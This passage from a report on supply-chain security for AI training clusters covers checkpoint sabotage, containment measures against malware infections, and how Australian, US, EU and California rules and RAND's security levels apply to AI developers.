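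Signing checkpoints would reveal an altered checkpoint, but it would not reveal an altered library that damages the weights before the job signs them. An operator can look for an altered library by regularly running a short calculation with a known answer and checking the result, allowing for normal rounding differences. Malware that recognises the test could still evade it by behaving correctly until the test ends.

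In October 2024 ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, said it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with the training of a research model. It later sued him for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. According to unconfirmed posts, he had hidden code in shared model files. He reportedly denied responsibility. ByteDance said its commercial models were unaffected and that online reports greatly exaggerated the damage.

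This was an alleged attack by an insider, not a supply-chain attack. There is no well-documented public case of outsiders sabotaging a training run through an altered library or checkpoint. The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that such sabotage has never happened, because subtle sabotage is hard to recognise.

### Containing an infection

| Measure | Step it breaks | What it leaves open |
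|---|---|---|
| Short-lived, narrow credentials | Using stolen secrets to reach other systems | Anything the job itself is allowed to do |
| No outbound internet from training servers | Sending out secrets and fetching more malware | Spread and sabotage inside the cluster |
| Loading unknown models in isolation | Getting from a model file into a training job | Behaviour trained into the weights |
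| Read-only container images | Changing installed software | Malware already in the image |
| Separate build and training networks | Moving directly between build machines and training servers | Infected images that arrive through the registry |
| Rebuilding from known-clean media | Keeping a foothold after discovery | Altered firmware and stolen credentials |

Narrowing credentials deserves priority because the March malware relied on broad ones. A training job may need to read one dataset and write to one checkpoint folder, but it rarely needs to create containers or read the cluster's secrets. Operators can turn off the Kubernetes token for jobs that don't use it, block access to the metadata service and make the cluster reject privileged containers from ordinary jobs. The main drawback is the staff time it takes to work out what each job needs, and a job will fail if staff leave something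 out.

Short-lived credentials help less against automated malware. The October attackers began testing stolen Amazon credentials about four and a half hours after taking them, and a one-hour credential would have expired by then. But the March malware tried to use cloud credentials within seconds.

Blocking outbound internet access would have stopped the March malware from sending secrets to its server. The block also needs to cover popular sites such as GitHub. If malware from the earlier Trivy attack couldn't reach its own server, it could create a public repository in the victim's GitHub account and upload the stolen data there, according to Datadog Security Labs. Part of the October LiteLLM malware checked a file on GitHub for its next server's address. Training servers can usually do without the internet if a private mirror supplies their packages and models.

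Staff can isolate an unknown model by testing it on a temporary machine with no credentials, no internet access and no permission to write to shared storage. They can then copy only the weights to the cluster, in a data-only format, and delete the machine.

Read-only images prevent malware from adding a startup file to the installed packages. The March malware wrote its service to the user's home folder and wrote later programs to a temporary folder, so both folders should disappear when the container stops. Shared Python folders should also be read-only for jobs. Jobs still need to write checkpoints, but the storage system can keep older copies that jobs can't change or delete.

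Build machines usually need access to public packages, so they are likely to encounter malware first. They should be able to add new images to the registry but not overwrite old ones or access checkpoints. Training servers should have read-only access to the registry. These restrictions, combined with a staged rollout, give the operator time to find an infected image before it reaches the whole cluster.

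Recovering from an infection takes more than removing the malicious package. Datadog Security Labs recommends replacing every credential the malware could have reached and rebuilding critical systems from known-good images. The operator should first disconnect the affected servers, then cancel the old credentials, rebuild the systems, and only then give new credentials to the clean machines. Otherwise, any remaining malware can steal the new credentials.

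Creating a new key doesn't necessarily cancel the old one. TechRadar reports that Beaumont found stolen keys that still worked nearly five months after the March attack, although the organisation concerned insisted it had replaced them. The Hacker News reports that the FBI warned in July that attackers would probably use credentials from the campaign long after the theft.

The operator also has to choose a checkpoint saved before the infection, which can be expensive. For a job on 4,096 GPUs at $2 per GPU-hour, going back five days would waste computing worth:

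4,096 × 24 × 5 × $2 ≈ $983,000

With that much at stake, staff may be tempted to keep a checkpoint they can't vouch for. A company should therefore decide in advance who can order a return to an older checkpoint and what evidence they need.

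## What security guidance and law ask of AI developers

Governments have published detailed advice on AI supply chains, but AI companies can mostly choose which advice to follow. The binding rules apply mainly to defence contractors and to companies that sell hardware or software in the EU.

### The Australian guidance and its American edition

The Australian Signals Directorate (2025) published guidance on AI supply chains in October 2025. On 5 March 2026 it issued a revised version with agencies from seven other countries, including Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and the US National Security Agency (NSA). The NSA lists a document with almost the same title, dated 13 March, so the American guidance of March 2026 is the revised Australian document.

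For hardware, the guidance recommends signed drivers and firmware, verified boot and separate management networks. For software, it recommends checking hashes, signatures or provenance, scanning for malware and keeping a bill of materials. For models, it recommends file formats that can't run code and a registry of versions that staff have tested and approved. The March version added the registry. It also added advice to quarantine outside data on isolated systems before using it, according to the Australian Signals Directorate's list of changes, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026).

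Most of this guidance is sound, but some of it is too general to protect a cluster. Several Supermicro boards required signed firmware and still accepted altered images. The guidance also recommends using trusted sources, which would not have helped against LiteLLM, a well-known package whose release process published the malware. It doesn't mention waiting before installing new releases, although a three-day wait would have stopped most known attacks on AI packages.

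The guidance is voluntary, and no auditor checks whether companies follow it. The Directorate tells each organisation to set its own priorities. It also suggests putting audit rights into supplier contracts so that customers can check suppliers' claims. A large AI company could probably get such a clause from a small vendor, but a small GPU-rental company is unlikely to get one from NVIDIA.

### The US defence act

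The US defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 became law on 18 December 2025. Section 1512 gave the defence department 180 days to adopt a security policy for its AI systems. According to the text in AGORA's database of AI laws, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), the policy must address malicious code in model files, tampering with models and supply-chain attacks, and set standards for testing and auditing. The department had until 31 August 2026 to send Congress a report on the gaps in its security.

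Section 1513 extends to contractors by requiring the department to write a security framework for the AI systems it acquires and then add the requirements to its procurement rules. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) covers source code, model weights and training data, and lists counterfeit parts and poisoned data as supply-chain risks. Contractors with the most capable systems would have to provide protection similar to that of national security systems.

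But section 1513 sets no deadline for the framework, as the law firm Crowell & Moring points out in *CMMC for AI?*. The department must also weigh the benefits of each requirement against how much it would slow AI development.

Congress told the department to build on the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), its existing scheme for checking contractors' security. From 10 November 2026, CMMC would have required contractors that handle certain sensitive information to pass an assessment by an outside firm. The Department of War (2026), as the defence department is also known, suspended this requirement on 13 July to reduce costs and bureaucracy. According to National Law Review's *DoD Suspends CMMC Deadlines and Seeks to Reassess Requirements* (2026), contractors still have to assess themselves, and the government can still assess selected companies. Federal News Network's *RFI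 offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reports that by late October a task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps to address the program's problems. Unless the department restores outside assessments, contractors could end up with binding AI security requirements that they mostly check themselves.

Another section bars the department from using AI systems from DeepSeek and from countries including China and Russia, with case-by-case waivers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). The department can easily recognise a model sold under DeepSeek's name, but it needs a reliable record of the starting model to recognise one that a contractor has adapted from DeepSeek's public weights and renamed.

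*FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601* (2025), as recorded in AGORA, directs the NSA to write guidance on protecting AI from theft or sabotage by hostile states, including through the supply chain. The section places no duty on private companies, and the NSA may classify the guidance.

### Reporting under the EU Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software sold in the EU, which would normally include servers, network cards and commercial drivers. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and flaws in their products that attackers are exploiting.

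The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* requires a server maker that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its management controller to send an early warning within 24 hours and a full notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. For a severe incident, the final report is due a month after the full notification. The reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cyber-security agency.

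The duty also covers products sold before it began. But a manufacturer that knew about an attack before 11 September doesn't have to report it, according to ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions*. A server maker that learned in 2025 that attackers were exploiting the MegaRAC flaw in its products would therefore not have to report those attacks.

A hijacked release can count as a severe incident, because the Act's definition includes events that could introduce malicious code into a product or a customer's systems. Reporting would rarely stop the initial infection. LiteLLM's malicious October release was on PyPI for 104 minutes, and the first warning isn't due for 24 hours. But manufacturers must also inform affected users, who could then replace stolen credentials. According to ComplexDiscovery's *Cyber Resilience Act reporting starts Sept. 11 on an unfinished platform* (2026), the reports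 don't enter a public register, so operators can't look them up.

Breaking the Act's reporting rules can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. ComplexDiscovery interprets the Act as allowing these fines only from 11 December 2027, although no authority has confirmed this. Most of the Act's other duties begin on the same date, according to Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). One is to check the security of third-party components, including open-source ones, before building them into a product.

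Under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, duties for open-source software depend on who supplies it and whether they do so commercially. A volunteer who publishes a library without any commercial activity has no duties. A company that sells a product containing the library is a manufacturer and is responsible for the whole product, including the library. "Stewards", organisations such as foundations that give sustained support to open-source software intended for commercial use, have lighter duties than manufacturers.

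Open-source stewards must have a documented security policy, report exploited flaws they learn about, and share information on flaws with the open-source community, according to GitHub's *What the EU’s new software legislation means for developers* (2024). ENISA says their reporting duty starts on 11 December 2027, 15 months after the manufacturers' duty. Authorities can require a steward to correct a failure but can't fine the steward, according to the OpenSSF's *OSS Stewards Obligations Checklist*.

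Under these rules, a company that trains models on its own cluster is a customer for the servers, not their manufacturer. It becomes a manufacturer if it sells a product such as a downloadable coding tool in the EU. The EU's separate AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to adequately protect the models and their physical infrastructure, but it doesn't specify which packages or firmware they must check.

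### RAND's five security levels

Many people in AI policy describe how strong a company's protection should be with a scale from the research institute RAND's report *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024). Each level describes the attackers that a company at that level should usually be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers | Approximate resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
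| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading state hacking agencies | 100 people, one year, $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

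Nevo and colleagues include supply-chain attacks among the ways to steal model weights. An attacker might alter equipment an AI company buys or outside code it uses, or go through a vendor with access to its information. The LiteLLM attacks fit level 3, since criminals carried them out mostly with stolen credentials. The XZ Utils attacker spent more than two years gaining the maintainer's trust, which looks more like level 4, although nobody knows who was responsible. At level 5, a state might infiltrate a chip maker and get its malicious firmware signed as genuine.

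Nevo and colleagues recommend confidential computing to protect weights while a model is running. To defend against the most capable states, they also propose physical limits on how much data can leave the system, completely isolated networks for training and research, and new hardware that lets people use a model without being able to copy its weights. These measures help when an operator can't verify every component, because they make it harder for a compromised component to send the weights out.

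A company aiming for the top two levels would also need its suppliers to provide independent reviews of their firmware, builds that outsiders can reproduce, and a record of who handled each server between the factory and the data center. Few suppliers offer all of these for a complete GPU server today.

The scale measures how well a company protects its weights from theft, so it is less useful for judging protection against sabotage. An isolated network wouldn't stop an altered library from quietly damaging a training run, because the library doesn't need to send anything out.

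Nevo and colleagues concluded that protection against the most capable states would take years of further investment. The SL5 Task Force, a group working on designs for level 5, argues for starting early because companies can't easily rebuild a data center once it is running.

Based on Asad and Grunseid's single-server tests, confidential computing would add roughly $111–149 million to a training run that uses $1 billion of computing. This estimate leaves out research delays on an isolated network, where staff would have to bring in every new package and model through a controlled transfer. For a company racing its competitors, those delays could matter more than the extra computing cost.

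### What AI developers publish

Google DeepMind used RAND's scale in the 2025 versions of its Frontier Safety Framework, which recommends higher security levels for models with more dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's 2025 Responsible Scaling Policy was more specific about the supply chain. For its more capable models, Anthropic expected a software inventory, checks that files were unaltered, a rule that only approved programs could run, and controls on buying hardware. It also called for independent testing, with the findings going to Anthropic's management rather than the public.

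A California law that took effect on 1 January 2026 requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they protect unreleased model weights from theft and unauthorised changes. Developers may not make materially false statements about whether they follow their frameworks, and the state can seek up to $1 million for a violation. But developers can remove details for security reasons, and the law doesn't require an outside audit, though an employee could still expose a false claim.

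Outsiders can check the format of a released model and any signature on it, but they can't see which package versions run inside a company's training cluster, how long the company waits before installing new ones, or whether anyone has reviewed the cluster's firmware. General security certificates such as ISO 27001 involve outside auditors, but they mainly examine how a company manages its risks and don't search its packages for backdoors.

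| Source | Hardware | Software | Models | Binding? | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian guidance | Signed firmware, verified boot | Hashes, signatures, bill of materials | Safe formats, approved versions | No | None required |
| US defence act, section 1513 | Counterfeit parts; details to follow | Details to follow | Theft, tampering, poisoned data | Once in contracts | Undecided; related outside assessments suspended |
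| EU reporting duties | Exploited flaws, severe incidents | The same | Where part of a covered product | Yes, for manufacturers | Authorities; reports not public |
| RAND's levels | Confidential computing; special hardware at the top | Controls on outside code | Protection from theft | No | None required |
| California law | No specific list | No specific list | Protection of unreleased weights | Yes, for the largest developers | State enforcement, but no required audit |

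### Who should pay

Volunteer maintainers have the strongest case for being exempt from security duties. They give their software away, usually with no warranty, and never agreed to protect a billion-dollar cluster. New duties might also drive them away. The volunteer who maintained XZ Utils was already struggling to keep up when the attacker offered to help. But only maintainers can secure their own accounts, and one careless maintainer can expose thousands of companies. It is reasonable to expect them to use two-factor login, which takes little time, but not to provide a 24-hour security team.

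When PyPI blocked the malicious LiteLLM versions in March, it stopped new downloads from PyPI for all users, without each company having to act. That is a good reason to give registries more responsibility, but PyPI is run by a charity, the Python Software Foundation, and doesn't charge for downloads. In September 2025 the foundation and several other registry operators published a joint statement, *Open Infrastructure is Not Free*, arguing that heavy commercial users should help cover the costs.

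Some AI companies have begun to contribute. In January 2026 the Python Software Foundation announced that Anthropic would give it $1.5 million over two years, largely for security work that includes automated review of new PyPI packages. The gift averages $750,000 a year. A 4,096-GPU job could waste more than that amount in computing time if an infection forced it to redo five days of work.

Hardware vendors are in a different position because customers pay them and only they can sign fixes for their firmware. They also keep most of the source code closed, so customers can't write the fixes themselves. The vendors' best defense is that many buyers don't want to pay for stronger protection, which is the reason Intel gave for not defending against physical attacks such as TEE.fail. That is a fair argument for leaving out expensive features, but it doesn't excuse a faulty signature check or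 a test key left in a finished product. The EU's approach of making the manufacturer responsible seems right here.

AI companies decide what to install and have the most to lose. They can afford lock files, private mirrors and isolated test machines, and nobody else can set these up for them. Their best objection is that a single company gets only a small part of the benefit from securing shared software. Suppose a review of a widely used library costs $500,000 and saves each of 20 companies $100,000 in expected losses. The review is worth $2 million to them together, but any company that paid for it alone would lose $400,000, so each has a reason to wait for another to pay. If all 20 shared the cost, each would pay $25,000 and come out $75,000 ahead. A common fund, or a registry fee for heavy commercial users, could spread the cost without charging the volunteers who write the code.
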